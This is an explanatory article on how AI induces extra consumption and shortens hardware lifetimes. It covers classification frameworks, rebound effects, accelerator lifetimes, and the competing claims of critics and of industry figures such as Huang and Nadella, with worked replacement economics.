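# Induction and obsolescence: how AI affects the use of other resources and the lifetime of hardware

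## What induction and obsolescence mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) consumes resources most visibly through its equipment. Factories use metals, water and energy to make the chips, and data centres use electricity to run them. AI can also change how much people consume of other things. An induction effect occurs when people's use of a technology increases the use of another resource. Printers, for example, increase the use of paper. An obsolescence effect occurs when a technology, or a change in it, shortens another product's useful life by making that product incompatible, unsupported or uncompetitive. For example, a phone may still work but no longer receive software updates.

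Both terms are older than the present generation of AI and come from a small field of research on the environmental effects of information and communication technology (ICT). The burden of the equipment itself is comparatively easy to study, because a meter can record a data centre's electricity. It is harder to study a parcel that nobody would have ordered without AI, or the two years of use left in a phone when its owner threw it away, because neither can be measured directly. Much of the disagreement about induction and obsolescence therefore starts with how to define them and what to compare with what.

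### From three orders of effect to a matrix

Most classifications in the field go back to a report that Frans Berkhout and Julia Hertin wrote in 2001 for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They distinguished three orders of effect. First-order effects come directly from producing and using information and communication technology (ICT). Second-order effects arise when ICT changes production processes, products and distribution systems. Third-order effects arise when it changes lifestyles and values.

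A year later, Hertin and Berkhout (2002) published a short version of the argument, with examples of benefit and harm for each order. Electronic waste was a direct harm, online shopping done in addition to usual shopping trips was an indirect harm, and growth in long-distance travel was a structural harm. They judged the direct effects small compared with the other two, but admitted that little rigorous analysis existed. In *De-materialising and re-materialising*, Berkhout and Hertin (2004) attributed this gap to ICT's pervasive effect on economic activity, which makes its environmental impacts hard to trace and measure.

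In their 2002 article, Hertin and Berkhout wrote that rapid innovation had led to a high turnover of hardware and software and a fast-growing waste stream, with about six million tonnes of electrical and electronic waste in the European Union in 1998. They classed this as a direct effect, a matter of how much equipment people make and throw away. Later authors treat obsolescence as an effect of applying the technology. The same discarded computer can therefore appear in either category, and adding the two together risks counting it twice.

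The concept of induction has a separate origin in transport research. Hilty and Lohmann (2013), in *An Annotated Bibliography of Conceptual Frameworks in ICT for Sustainability*, trace it to a 1989 typology by Patricia Mokhtarian, in which telecommunications can replace a trip, stimulate a new one, or help a transport network carry more traffic. Lorenz Hilty generalised these effects as substitution, induction and optimisation, and in a 2008 book used them to link the life cycle of an ICT product with the life cycles of other products.

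Hilty also published a matrix in 2008 and revised it several times. Its rows are the three orders of effect, and its two columns are ICT as part of the problem and ICT as part of the solution. The bibliography's account of the 2008 book mentions only substitution, induction and optimisation. By the time Hilty and Aebischer (2015), in *ICT for Sustainability*, printed the matrix again, obsolescence had joined them, and the middle row held four effects of applying ICT:

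- Induction: ICT stimulates the consumption of another resource. A printer gets through paper faster than a typewriter does.
- Obsolescence: ICT shortens the useful life of another resource through incompatibility. A device becomes obsolete when software updates no longer support it.
- Substitution: the use of ICT replaces the use of another resource. An e-book reader can replace printed books, which helps only if enough books go unprinted (30 to 40 of them, according to a life-cycle study that Bieser and Coroamă (2020), in *Direkte und indirekte Umwelteffekte der Informations- und Kommunikationstechnologie*, cite).
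- Optimisation: the use of ICT reduces the use of another resource. A smart home needs less heating because its controls take account of where the occupants are, which windows are open and what weather is on the way.

The top row lists the production, use and disposal of the equipment. All three are in the problem column because they are burdens that come with having any ICT at all. The bottom row lists slow changes in the whole economy, with rebound effects and new risks on one side and a move towards sustainable production and consumption on the other.

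Three engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium have since applied the matrix to AI. In *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*, Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) kept the definitions almost word for word and replaced ICT with AI. For the solution column, they cite the Belgian company Shayp, which detects water leaks with AI, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which reported a lower cooling bill for its data centres. They say less about the problem column. One sentence names induction and obsolescence together as leading to rebound effects, and the rest of the passage is about rebound, with no example of a product that AI has made obsolete. The best example of induction is in their discussion of benefits, where they note that oil and gas companies adopted AI early to improve exploration and extraction, and that this could make fossil fuels cheaper and raise their output. The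 categories evidently fit AI, but evidence that AI shortens the life of anything has to come from other sources.

### Direct effect, induction and rebound

Rottenberg and colleagues treat direct effects in a separate section but combine induction and rebound. An AI example of each of the three shows how they differ.

The direct effects of AI include the electricity that a data centre uses to run it and the mining, manufacture and disposal that its chips require. Rottenberg and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. AI accounts for only part of that, and estimates of its share vary widely.

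Suppose an online shop adds an AI assistant, and its customers start to order things they would not otherwise have bought. The extra goods, cardboard and delivery fuel are induction, while the assistant's own electricity is a direct effect. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, a 2026 review, has a category for such cases called shifts in consumer behaviour, which it lists separately from rebound. Its example is targeted advertising that uses AI to increase consumption.

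Rebound is extra consumption that follows an efficiency gain and cancels part or all of the expected saving. If chatbot queries become cheaper and people send more of them as a result, the extra queries are rebound. The idea dates from the nineteenth century, when the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that consumption rose as the use of coal became more efficient. Energy economists coined the name more than a century later (Gossart, 2015, *Rebound Effects and ICT*). They now distinguish direct rebound, in which people use more of the service that became cheaper, from indirect rebound, in which people spend the savings on something else. The savings can be time as well as money. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, gives the example of a household robot whose owner spends the free hours on travel.

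Growth alone does not prove rebound. Google reported that the energy for a median text prompt in its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in one year, and Rottenberg and colleagues compare this with the company's total emissions, which rose 54% between 2019 and 2024. The periods differ, and the total covers everything Google does. Even within AI, the total also grows when people take up a chatbot because it has become more capable, which is not a response to efficiency. Meta is a better-documented case. According to *Expert Assessment*, its researchers found that efficiency improvements stimulated new uses of AI, which kept electricity demand rising.

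Scholars disagree on how to distinguish induction from rebound. Hilty and Aebischer treat the difference as one of perspective. An observer at the micro level sees induction when one application increases the use of one resource, and rebound is the aggregate result of many such processes at the macro level. Lange, Frick and colleagues (2023), in *The induction effect*, distinguish the two by cause. They reserve rebound for the consequences of efficiency and use induction for consumption that "new options" cause or enable. Their cases are online shopping, smart homes and the pace of life.

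The causal distinction is easier to apply to AI because it does not depend on the scale of analysis. An extra query that someone sends because queries are cheap is rebound, whether one counts a single user or a country. The distinction also shows why real cases mix induction and rebound. A shopping assistant that introduces customers to products they had never heard of induces purchases. If the same assistant finds them a lower price and they spend the difference on something else, that second purchase is rebound. A sales figure will include both kinds of purchase. Some research uses the term more broadly. *A Methodology for Assessing the Environmental Effects Induced by ICT Services* (Coroamă, Bergmark and colleagues, 2020) uses "induced effect" for any consequence of an ICT service beyond its own footprint, whether beneficial or harmful, including savings.

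### How a working product becomes obsolete

Hilty and Aebischer explain obsolescence through what they call the externalisation of control. Many processes need information as an input. A heating system, for example, needs information about when to switch on, which used to come from a thermostat or a person in the house. Once the system has an internet connection, an outside company can supply that information. This may bring benefits such as energy savings and remote maintenance, but it also makes the equipment dependent on the supplier. If a supplier with a monopoly on the information stops providing it, the owner's process is "no longer supported", and the capital invested in it loses its value.

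The mechanism depends on the monopoly. For example, a security camera might recognise faces using an AI model on its maker's servers. If the maker shuts down the servers and no other company can provide the service, the camera becomes useless, although its lens and motor still work. If the camera accepts recognition software from other firms, its owner can switch and keep using it. The same can happen to products that are not computers, such as the control system for window blinds that Hilty and Aebischer mention. They also observe that software suppliers have gone from updating every few years to updating within days, and that web-based applications come close to real-time control, which gives suppliers more continuous control over equipment they do not own. Bieser and Coroamă describe a milder version, in which updates slow a device down until its owner stops using it.

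An accelerator is a chip for AI calculations, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU). Its owner may decide to retire it even if it still runs every program and its maker still supports it, because a newer chip does the same work with less electricity, or more work in the same rack. Calling this obsolescence widens Hilty and Aebischer's definition, which gives incompatibility as the cause. They leave some room for it, since they write in a footnote that the withdrawal of a service is the mechanism most likely to result from ICT, but not the only possible one. In their vocabulary, though, the newer chip would be a substitute, a different resource that fulfils the same function.

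The wider definition is needed for AI hardware, because competition between generations of chips is an obvious reason to replace equipment, but it covers two different situations. An owner has no choice when a sole supplier withdraws a service, but can still decide whether to keep running old hardware after better hardware appears. That decision depends on the price of electricity, the supply of new chips and the demand for computing, so an old chip that was not worth running one year may be worth running the next if new ones are scarce.

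### Four lifetimes and two burdens

An accelerator's "lifetime" can mean at least four things. The table defines them and gives the event that ends each lifetime, and the age at which it happens, for one imaginary accelerator.

| Lifetime | Meaning | What ends it | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical life | The time until the device fails beyond repair | A fault in the chip's memory | 11 years |
| Support life | The time during which suppliers keep software, security updates or remote services working | The maker leaves the chip out of its new software releases | 8 years |
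| Book life | The period over which a company spreads the purchase cost in its accounts | The owner charges the last sixth of the price | 6 years |
| Economic life | The time during which running the device is worth more than it costs, counting other uses of its power and space | A newer chip would earn more in the same place | 5 years |

An accelerator's economic life ends when its owner would earn more by replacing it. Suppose that after five years the accelerator can still earn $9,000 a year and costs $2,000 a year in electricity, cooling and upkeep, leaving $7,000. The building has no spare power, so a new chip would have to take the old one's slot. The new chip would make $12,000 a year after its running costs and a year's share of its price, so keeping the old one costs the owner $5,000 a year in lost earnings. The owner therefore replaces it, even though it has six years of physical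 life and three years of support left, and a sixth of its price is still on the books.

If the same chip is instead in a building with spare power and space, the owner can run both chips, and the old one stays worthwhile until its earnings drop below $2,000. The owner might also give it less demanding work, which is called cascading, or sell it to someone who has room for it. A chip's economic life therefore depends on where it is and when. Book life is an estimate by the owner's accountants. It affects reported profit, but an accelerator does not stop working when its book value reaches zero, and changing the book life from six years to five does not in itself remove any hardware from use.

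An obsolescence effect shortens support life or economic life and leaves physical life as it was. What this wastes depends on how the burden of the device divides over time. Its embodied impact is the environmental burden of extracting the materials, manufacturing the device and transporting it. Its operational impact is the burden of the electricity and cooling it needs in use. Disposal comes on top of both. The embodied part is a fixed sum that the owner has already incurred on the first day, so a shorter life spreads it over fewer years:

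annual burden = (embodied impact ÷ years of use) + operational impact per year

Halving the years a device is used doubles its manufacturing impact per year of use. Replacing it with a more efficient device reduces the impact of electricity use. Which effect matters more depends on the device. Bieser and Coroamă report that manufacture accounts for much of the impact of laptops and phones, while electricity matters more for data centres and networks, which run day and night.

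### Harm and cause

Hilty and Aebischer criticise Hilty's own matrix, which lists induction and obsolescence effects in a column for problems. They argue that these effects cannot be judged harmful without an economy-wide assessment, which is also needed before judging substitution or optimisation effects beneficial. Sustainable development, in their view, is a property of the world as a whole. What one firm or household does interacts with what others do, through markets and other social mechanisms, so nobody can tell from an isolated action whether it helps or harms overall. They add that the matrix confuses levels of abstraction with categories of effect, and that rebound does not really belong in the bottom row because it describes how the micro level relates to the macro level.

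Induction and obsolescence can sometimes save resources. An AI assistant might persuade a customer to buy insulation, or a supplier might end support for a boiler controller that was wasting gas. Conversely, software that makes freight transport more efficient can also make it cheaper and so increase the amount of freight. Hilty, Arnfalk and colleagues (2006) simulated such effects across the European Union in *The relevance of information and communication technologies for environmental sustainability*, and found that the increases and reductions tended to cancel out.

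In the same chapter, Hilty and Aebischer address this with a new model that drops the two columns and describes the effects of ICT without sorting them into good and bad. Rottenberg and colleagues mention the criticism but keep the old matrix because, they argue, it forces the reader to consider positive and negative effects over both the short and the long term. That seems fair as long as the columns serve as a checklist. Induction and obsolescence can still be measured despite the objection, since one can establish that AI increased the sales of a product or shortened the life of a device. The net effect on the environment is a separate and much harder question. According to *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (2021), assessing it for even a single AI service means accounting for the whole application that the service is supposed to improve, as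 well as the service's own burdens.

Establishing the effect itself also takes more than counting. To say that AI caused something is to say that it would not have happened, or not as soon, without AI. Coroamă and colleagues put this as a subtraction. Let M be the occasions on which a service changes an existing activity, and R the additional occasions that exist only because the service is attractive, which is to say the direct rebound. The saving is then

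E = FP(A, M) − [FP(A′, M + R) + FP(S, M + R)]

where FP stands for environmental footprint, A for the activity as it would have been without the service, A′ for what remains of the activity once the service has changed it, and S for the service itself. A negative E means that the service has added to the burden. The trouble lies in the first term. Once the service exists, nobody can observe the activity without it, and nobody can tell for certain which occasions belong to M and which to R.

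New use of a service can be mistaken for substitution. Coroamă and colleagues describe a telecommunications company that credited its services with avoiding 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2010 and 29 million in 2013. Much of the claim rested on the assumption, used in both years, that 5.5% of mobile calls replaced a physical meeting. The number of calls grew abruptly between those years, but the number of meetings that people would otherwise have travelled to presumably did not. Most of the new calls were therefore probably rebound, and the growth in claimed savings came largely from applying the same percentage to more calls.

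Claims of harm are open to the same mistake in reverse. If customers order 1,000 parcels through an AI assistant and would have ordered 950 of them anyway, the assistant has induced 50, and counting all 1,000 overstates the effect twentyfold. If someone replaces a three-year-old phone to get AI features but would have replaced it six months later, the obsolescence effect is six months of lost use, not a whole phone. Hilty and Hercheui, in *ICT and Sustainable Development*, warn more generally against treating technology as a force that acts on society by itself. In their example, mobile working is only one of many things that change how much people travel.

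A study's results also depend on who takes part. Coroamă and colleagues cite a review of smart electricity meters in which small trials with volunteers reported savings of up to 15 to 20%, while broader studies with random samples found about 2%. Early users of an AI shopping tool may be just as unrepresentative.

An analyst can freeze the baseline when the service appeared or at the time of the assessment, or project how things would have developed without the service. Coroamă and colleagues prefer the projection, despite its uncertainty, because populations, incomes and other technologies would have kept changing. The choice can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose people kept their phones for an average of 36 months before AI features arrived and keep them for 37 months now. Against a baseline frozen at 36 months, AI appears to have added a month. But if phones were already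 lasting longer every year and the average would have reached 40 months without AI, then AI has shortened the average by three months.

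## The case that AI shortens hardware lives and increases consumption

Several groups of researchers believe that AI is already making equipment obsolete and increasing consumption. They think that public debate overlooks this because it concentrates on the electricity and water that data centres use. Their case consists of four claims, and each implies something that one could look for:

1. Chipmakers release new accelerators about once a year, and each generation makes older ones uncompetitive. Operators should then be retiring accelerators that still work, and sooner than they used to.
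2. Manufacturers tie AI features to new phones and computers. People should then be replacing their devices earlier than they would have without those features.
3. AI makes it cheaper to sell goods, extract raw materials and manufacture things. Total sales, extraction and output should then rise, not just move from one firm to another.
4. Firms spend what they save through efficiency on growth. Resource use should then keep rising even though each task needs less, and part of the rise should be a response to the saving.

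The claim about growth carries much of the weight. Without it, better chips and leaner software might eventually shrink the problem by themselves.

### New chips and new phones

Operators may replace accelerators early because new chips are so much more efficient. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, cite Koomey's law, the observation that the energy efficiency of computing has historically doubled about every 1.57 years. At that pace, a five-year-old chip needs about nine times as much electricity as a new one for the same work, so an operator with a fixed supply of power could do much more computing by replacing it. Luccioni et al. write that GPUs can in theory last about five years, but that the push for higher performance leads to more frequent upgrades. They support this with a projection of future electronic waste rather than records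 of when operators retired their chips.

Competition may also lead operators to replace working hardware. According to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the pressure to deploy each new generation encourages frequent replacement and leaves large quantities of retired equipment. The paper rates the pace of replacement as slow for traditional AI, moderate for generative AI and rapid for agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). These ratings are qualitative and do not specify a number of years.

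*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that servers may have short economic lives because new hardware keeps arriving, and that heat may also wear GPUs out faster. Owners can afford short lives because a new data centre typically earns back its initial cost within a few quarters. If demand for computing rises permanently, they must keep buying replacements, and they buy more when hardware lives are shorter. An operator that keeps 60,000 accelerators running needs 10,000 replacements a year if each is used for six years, and 20,000 if each is used for three.

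The same work concedes in a footnote that replacement cycles may now be longer, because Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is slowing down. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (*Expert Assessment* above), Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) report that owners often retire servers before the end of their technical life, but also that typical replacement cycles may be getting longer. This admission is somewhat more credible because they are among the most worried writers on the subject.

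Those who make this case also argue that producing newer accelerators causes more emissions. Google's life-cycle assessment of its own chips found that the embodied emissions of a TPU rose 1.8-fold between a model released in 2020 and one released in 2024. However, emissions per calculation have fallen from one generation to the next, so the higher embodied emissions per chip do not by themselves make replacement wasteful.

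For phones, the case rests on compatibility. Luccioni and colleagues point to Apple Intelligence, a set of AI functions that Apple launched in 2024 and that runs only on the most recent generations of iPhone. They expect the pressure to upgrade to grow as more products include AI, such as speakers, microwaves and refrigerators that can answer questions or suggest recipes. Owners of older iPhones do have to buy a newer one to get Apple's AI functions, but Luccioni and colleagues give no figures on how many did so, or how much earlier than they had planned. An older phone can also still do everything it did before, so this is a weaker kind of obsolescence than the withdrawal of a service.

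### Why efficiency may not reduce consumption

If r is the amount of a resource that one task needs and N is the number of tasks, total use is

R = r × N

When r halves, R rises only if N more than doubles. Jevons' paradox is the case in which N grows enough that R rises despite the fall in r. For this to happen when the price of a task falls in proportion to r, demand must be responsive enough that a 1% price cut raises N by more than 1%.

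Luccioni and colleagues argue that business incentives increase N. Firms develop AI in an economic system that rewards rapid growth and ever more computing power. Venture capitalists and shareholders want returns soon, so a company that has made its AI cheaper to run has little reason to leave the freed capacity unused. The lower cost can create demand for new AI functions, which can require further hardware upgrades and so make existing hardware obsolete sooner.

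In their account, little pushes in the other direction. Few people call for AI companies to pay for the environmental damage they cause, and proposals to limit the scale of AI or tax the carbon of data centres have little support. The same incentives affect which applications succeed. Software that balances an electricity grid or manages a water supply may struggle to compete for funding with more lucrative applications. They therefore doubt that better measurement and engineering will be enough, and suggest policies that penalise unsustainable practices and business models that do not depend on perpetual growth.

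This is a plausible account of why a firm would want to expand, but whether the expansion exceeds the saving depends on the size of each. Profit-seeking firms also have reasons to economise, because electricity and chips are expensive and an accelerator can keep earning money after its owner has paid for it.

Luccioni and colleagues present data showing growth alongside efficiency gains. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, shipped 3.7 million of them in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the hardware had become more efficient. Data centres have also been spending a smaller share of their electricity on cooling and other overheads, while their total consumption has risen. As with Google's emissions, this growth does not prove rebound. Some of the GPUs shipped also replaced working ones while others added to the total, and only the replacements bear on obsolescence.

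Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They cite the economist Steve Sorrell's criticism that Jevons' paradox oversimplifies how efficiency, economic growth and behaviour affect one another. They also note that similar warnings about computing's electricity use during the dot-com boom proved wrong, partly because forecasters had not allowed for improvements in data centres. But they don't think AI will necessarily follow the same course.

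They use "induction" differently from Hilty, applying it to cases where extra consumption exceeds what efficiency saved. In fast fashion, for example, each garment takes fewer natural resources to make, but people buy many more garments. This is rebound under the causal distinction made by Lange and colleagues. Their main AI example, targeted advertising, fits Hilty's meaning better, since an advertisement can sell something without any gain in efficiency. They say that quantitative evidence on AI's role in online sales is hard to obtain because companies treat the details as trade secrets.

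### Competition, advertising and oil

Schön and colleagues, who wrote for the German Informatics Society, add that competition puts pressure on even managers who would prefer to be careful about the environment to copy less careful rivals. A company that delays a product to study its environmental effects may lose its market position to one that does not. A company also has lower expenses if it leaves environmental costs for others to bear than if it pays them itself.

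They also describe a "Consumption-Reinvestment Loop", in which companies use AI to recommend and advertise products, and people buy more. The extra purchases use resources and raise profits, which the companies invest in more sophisticated AI to sell still more. The loop works as described only if advertising increases total consumption. If it mainly moves customers from one brand to another, the successful advertiser's profits can grow while resource use stays about the same.

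These arguments rely mostly on other people's writing. The study combines a narrative review, for which one of the three authors selected the sources, with six interviews on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste. It presents the interviews as illustrations, not as empirical evidence. It cites Luccioni and colleagues for the statement that firms tend to reinvest efficiency gains in expansion, so the two works do not support that claim independently. The study's best evidence is Meta's finding about its own use of AI.

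A specialist at a waste-robotics company said in an interview that some customers buy its sorting robots if the investment pays for itself in less than two years. The specialist also described a pessimistic possibility in which manufacturers use recycled material in addition to all the new material they can get, so better recycling increases production. Another interviewee, an expert in climate technology policy, worried that AI would keep oil and gas producers competitive for longer, and compared it with fracking, which opened up reserves that companies could not reach before. Fracking shows that a new technique can increase supply, but not how much AI will do so.

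Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026) focus on harmful applications in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*. They observe that research on the "sustainability of AI" studies the burden of the equipment, while research on "AI for sustainability" looks for environmentally useful applications, and that neither examines what most existing applications do to the environment. They call this missing subject "AI against sustainability". They expect harm because an oil company, a deep-sea mining firm or an advertiser can use AI to become more productive just as a wind farm can.

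This reasoning extends the case beyond AI companies, since an oil producer can use AI to expand even if the AI itself becomes no more efficient. Kunkel and colleagues support it by citing two oil and gas figures from other works. One is that AI and digitalisation can reduce production costs by 10 to 20%. That figure comes from a 2017 International Energy Agency report on digital technology in general, so it predates today's generative AI.

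The other figure, that the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas as in renewable and nuclear energy in 2022, misdescribes a finding about purchases. *Counting own goals* (Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra, 2026) used input-output tables, which record what each part of the economy buys from the others but leave out financial investment. It found that for each dollar of digital goods and services going to renewable and nuclear energy, more than four went to oil and gas. The tables' "digital" sector includes telecommunications, post and printing, and their oil and gas sector includes refineries and gas-fired power stations. The ratio shows that oil and gas is a much larger customer for digital technology than renewable and nuclear energy, but it does not isolate AI or measure any additional oil.

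Better figures are lacking partly because companies do not have to publish them. Kunkel and colleagues want AI developers to account for the environmental effects of what their customers do with AI. An interviewee of Schön and colleagues similarly complained that technology companies promise to become climate neutral but leave their services to oil and gas producers out of the calculation.

### How much researchers have measured

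Noemi Luna Carmeno, Tiago Domingos and Daniel O'Neill reviewed 1,291 studies, selected from 6,655 records, in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*. Of the 1,291 studies, 523 concerned the environment. Only 11% of the environmental studies, or roughly 58, dealt with systemic effects, which they define as indirect, long-term consequences of changes in behaviour or institutions. About 18 of the systemic studies (31%) addressed rebound, and about 23 (40%) addressed changes in consumer behaviour.

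They describe this research as limited and mostly conceptual, and list quantifying rebound effects among the gaps. They found no study that explicitly assessed whether AI reinforces emissions-intensive sectors such as fossil fuels. Their main searches covered work up to the end of 2024, and they added some later studies by following citations, so newer research may have begun to fill the gaps.

Even so, they state in their table of key findings that AI speeds up hardware turnover and that efficiency gains in AI are triggering rebound. For the second claim, they note only that efficiency improves while total electricity use keeps growing, which again does not prove rebound.

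Across the literature, 82% of environmental studies present AI's effects as positive. Studies of particular applications account for much of this, with 92% favourable, compared with 53% of systemic studies. Researchers often choose applications designed to help the environment, such as smart electricity grids, and pay little attention to effects elsewhere in the economy. The number of favourable studies is therefore weak evidence against the pessimistic view, though the conceptual papers also do little to confirm it.

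### The facts on which the case depends

For accelerators, the question is how long they stay in use, including after operators move them to less demanding work or sell them. Some investors also claim that the chips have short lives, but only records of actual use can show whether this is true. For phones and computers, the question is whether AI features lead people to replace their devices sooner.

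Whether early replacement wastes resources depends on the balance between embodied and operational impact. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) examines this balance for a single server, counting water use and the depletion of minerals and metals as well as the effect on the climate. The amount of waste also depends on whether the old hardware goes to another user, who may keep it running for years, or to a landfill, where nothing is recovered.

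The remaining question is whether people buy, travel and extract more in total than they would have without AI. The answer could differ from the answers about hardware. Accelerators might stay in use for a decade while AI advertising increases clothing sales, or operators might scrap them after three years while shoppers buy no more than before.

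## The case that AI hardware lasts and that early replacement can pay

Those who doubt that AI wastes hardware and increases consumption make three arguments. Some say that accelerators remain useful for many years and that operators keep them. Others defend early replacement because a new chip does the same work with less electricity. A third group accepts that AI increases some kinds of consumption but believes it saves more elsewhere. Some advocates of each argument make money from AI.

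### Why old chips stay in use

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the best-known case for durability at the company's GTC conference in Berlin in October 2026. He told Yahoo Finance that Nvidia's accelerators can stay productive for eight years or longer and that the usual assumption of four years is out of date, as summarised in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk*. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋定调，GPU能用8年* (2026), a Chinese report for investors, lists his reasons. The chips can run all kinds of AI models for many cloud providers, Nvidia keeps improving their software, and there are enough buyers to support a market for used ones. Nvidia also designs Blackwell, its current generation, and Vera Rubin, the next, to last seven to eight years.

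The claim that AI hardware physically lasts is the easiest part of the case to defend. A chip has no moving parts, and an operator can replace a broken fan or power supply without replacing the chip. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, dismisses the idea that GPUs are broken and useless after three years, according to the Korean news report *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026). Operators' failure records are a better test of physical life than a manufacturer's design target.

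A long economic life is harder to defend, and the main argument for it is cascading. As 박 describes it, operators can use the newest GPUs for training and move older ones to inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Training a large model uses thousands of chips that have to work in step, so operators want the fastest chips and connections they can get. Inference is often less demanding, and a small model may need only one chip. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, has signed a contract that runs until 2029 for A100 chips, a model from 2020.

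Software can also raise a chip's output after its owner has bought it. In his March 2026 keynote, published in Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), Huang explained why Nvidia keeps improving software for old products. Its GPUs share a compatible design and a programming platform called CUDA, so one improvement can benefit millions of them. Writing the software costs Nvidia about the same however many chips use it, so the cost of support per old chip is low as long as many are still running. On a 2026 earnings call, Microsoft reported a 40% gain in inference throughput for the models that its Copilot assistant uses most. However, it credited both software and hardware work, and the figure does not show how much of the gain came on old chips.

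Support from Nvidia extends a chip's life only while Nvidia chooses to provide it. Hilty and Aebischer describe this dependence on a supplier, although here the supplier is using its control to keep equipment useful. Huang's reasoning implies that support becomes less worthwhile as fewer chips survive.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took a similar position on 18 November 2026 at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, paraphrases him as saying that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella at DealBook*, reports that he also said in the same interview that Microsoft can follow behind the most advanced models with far less computing power. If so, the company would have less need to put the newest chips everywhere. Nadella's position is vaguer than Huang's because neither remark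 gives a number of years.

Demand for computing has also exceeded supply, which keeps old chips in use. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Microsoft was giving chips to Copilot ahead of customers of Azure, its cloud service. In May, Huang had said that GPUs his company sold four or five years earlier were rising in price "faster than good wine" (Milken Institute, 2026). According to 凤凰网, Elon Musk argued on an earnings call for SpaceX, which runs its own AI data centres, that a given amount of computing becomes more valuable with time because better models produce more useful intelligence from the same electricity. As evidence, he said that the H100, a chip from 2022, rents for more now than when it was new.

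High rents show that old chips are useful now, but not how long they will stay useful. Rajgopal, an accounting professor, warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and its prices swing with shortages and gluts. An eight-year life for a Blackwell chip is a forecast, since the first ones went into service only about two years ago.

### Who gains from a long life

A belief that chips last would help Nvidia sell new ones, because many of its customers borrow to buy chips, and lenders offer better terms if the chips will still be worth something when the loan falls due. In the Berlin interview Huang called the risk of lending against Nvidia hardware "the lowest of any asset". 凤凰网 reports that Nvidia guarantees the resale value of chips in some financing deals, which lowers borrowing costs for firms such as CoreWeave. Nvidia would lose money on those guarantees if old chips became worthless.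 박 reports that Nvidia has also agreed with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to set up a financing platform that aims to attract more than $500 billion of outside money to AI infrastructure.

Operators benefit from using a longer hardware life in their accounts, because it raises their reported profit. In an example from Rajgopal, the yearly charge for a $40,000 chip, called depreciation, falls from $10,000 to $5,000 when the cost is spread over eight years instead of four. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, accuses the big technology companies of exploiting this. He thinks AI chips have an economic life of two to three years, while the companies spread the cost over five or six. By his estimate, they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

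The companies already assume five or six years, longer than the four Huang criticised, so his figure of eight would add two or three years to current practice, not double it. Rajgopal adds that old chips that still work do not prove the accounting is right. They are, however, evidence against the claim that operators are scrapping large numbers of working chips. Whether operators are doing so matters more for the environment than the accounting does, and neither Huang's forecast nor Burry's estimate settles it.

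### Why an operator may retire a working chip

The efficiency argument is that replacing an old chip does less harm than keeping it if the new chip saves enough electricity to outweigh the burden of manufacturing it. The burden of manufacturing the old chip is already in the past, so it is no reason to keep that chip. The break-even time depends on the hardware and the source of electricity.

Operators also have a commercial reason to replace chips early, which is strongest where a site's power supply is fixed. A data centre may have to wait years for a larger grid connection, and until then, every watt an old chip uses is unavailable to a new one. Huang, whose company sells the more efficient chips, made this point in a September 2025 podcast. He said performance per watt has to keep rising exponentially because a "watt is basically revenues in this future" (transcribed in The Singju Post,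 2025).

On Huang's figures, an AI data centre's electricity bill is small compared with its revenue. He estimates that a one-gigawatt centre costs about $50 billion to build and brings in about $40 billion a year, according to 凤凰网. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, running it at full power all year would take about $0.7 billion of electricity, less than 2% of the revenue. An operator with those finances would replace old chips mainly to get more work out of the same power, rather than to save on electricity.

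In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a site has 10 megawatts for chips and their cooling. It holds 10,000 old accelerators. Each uses 1 kilowatt and does one unit of work a year, which customers buy for $5,000. A new accelerator uses 2 kilowatts and does eight units a year, four times as much per watt. Koomey's law would imply about nine times as much after five years. Each new accelerator costs $50,000, which the operator spreads over five years.

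An old accelerator earns $4,300 a year after about $700 of electricity, but the operator would make $10,000 a year more by giving its power to new hardware. The kilowatt it uses could supply half of a new accelerator, and that half would do four units of work worth $20,000 a year. Subtracting $700 for electricity and $5,000 for half of the new chip's yearly cost leaves $14,300. Across the whole site, the old fleet earns $43 million a year after electricity, while 5,000 new accelerators would earn $143 million after electricity and their purchase cost.

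The result depends on what customers will pay, assuming that the operator can sell all the work at the same price:

| Price of one unit of work | Yearly profit with old fleet | Yearly profit with new fleet | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $43 million | $143 million | Replace |
| $1,667 | $9.7 million | $9.7 million | Either |
| $1,000 | $3 million | −$17 million | Keep |
| $500 | −$2 million | −$37 million | Switch off |

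The electricity bill is about $7 million with either fleet, so it does not affect the choice between them. It matters only at the bottom of the table, where customers pay too little to cover it.

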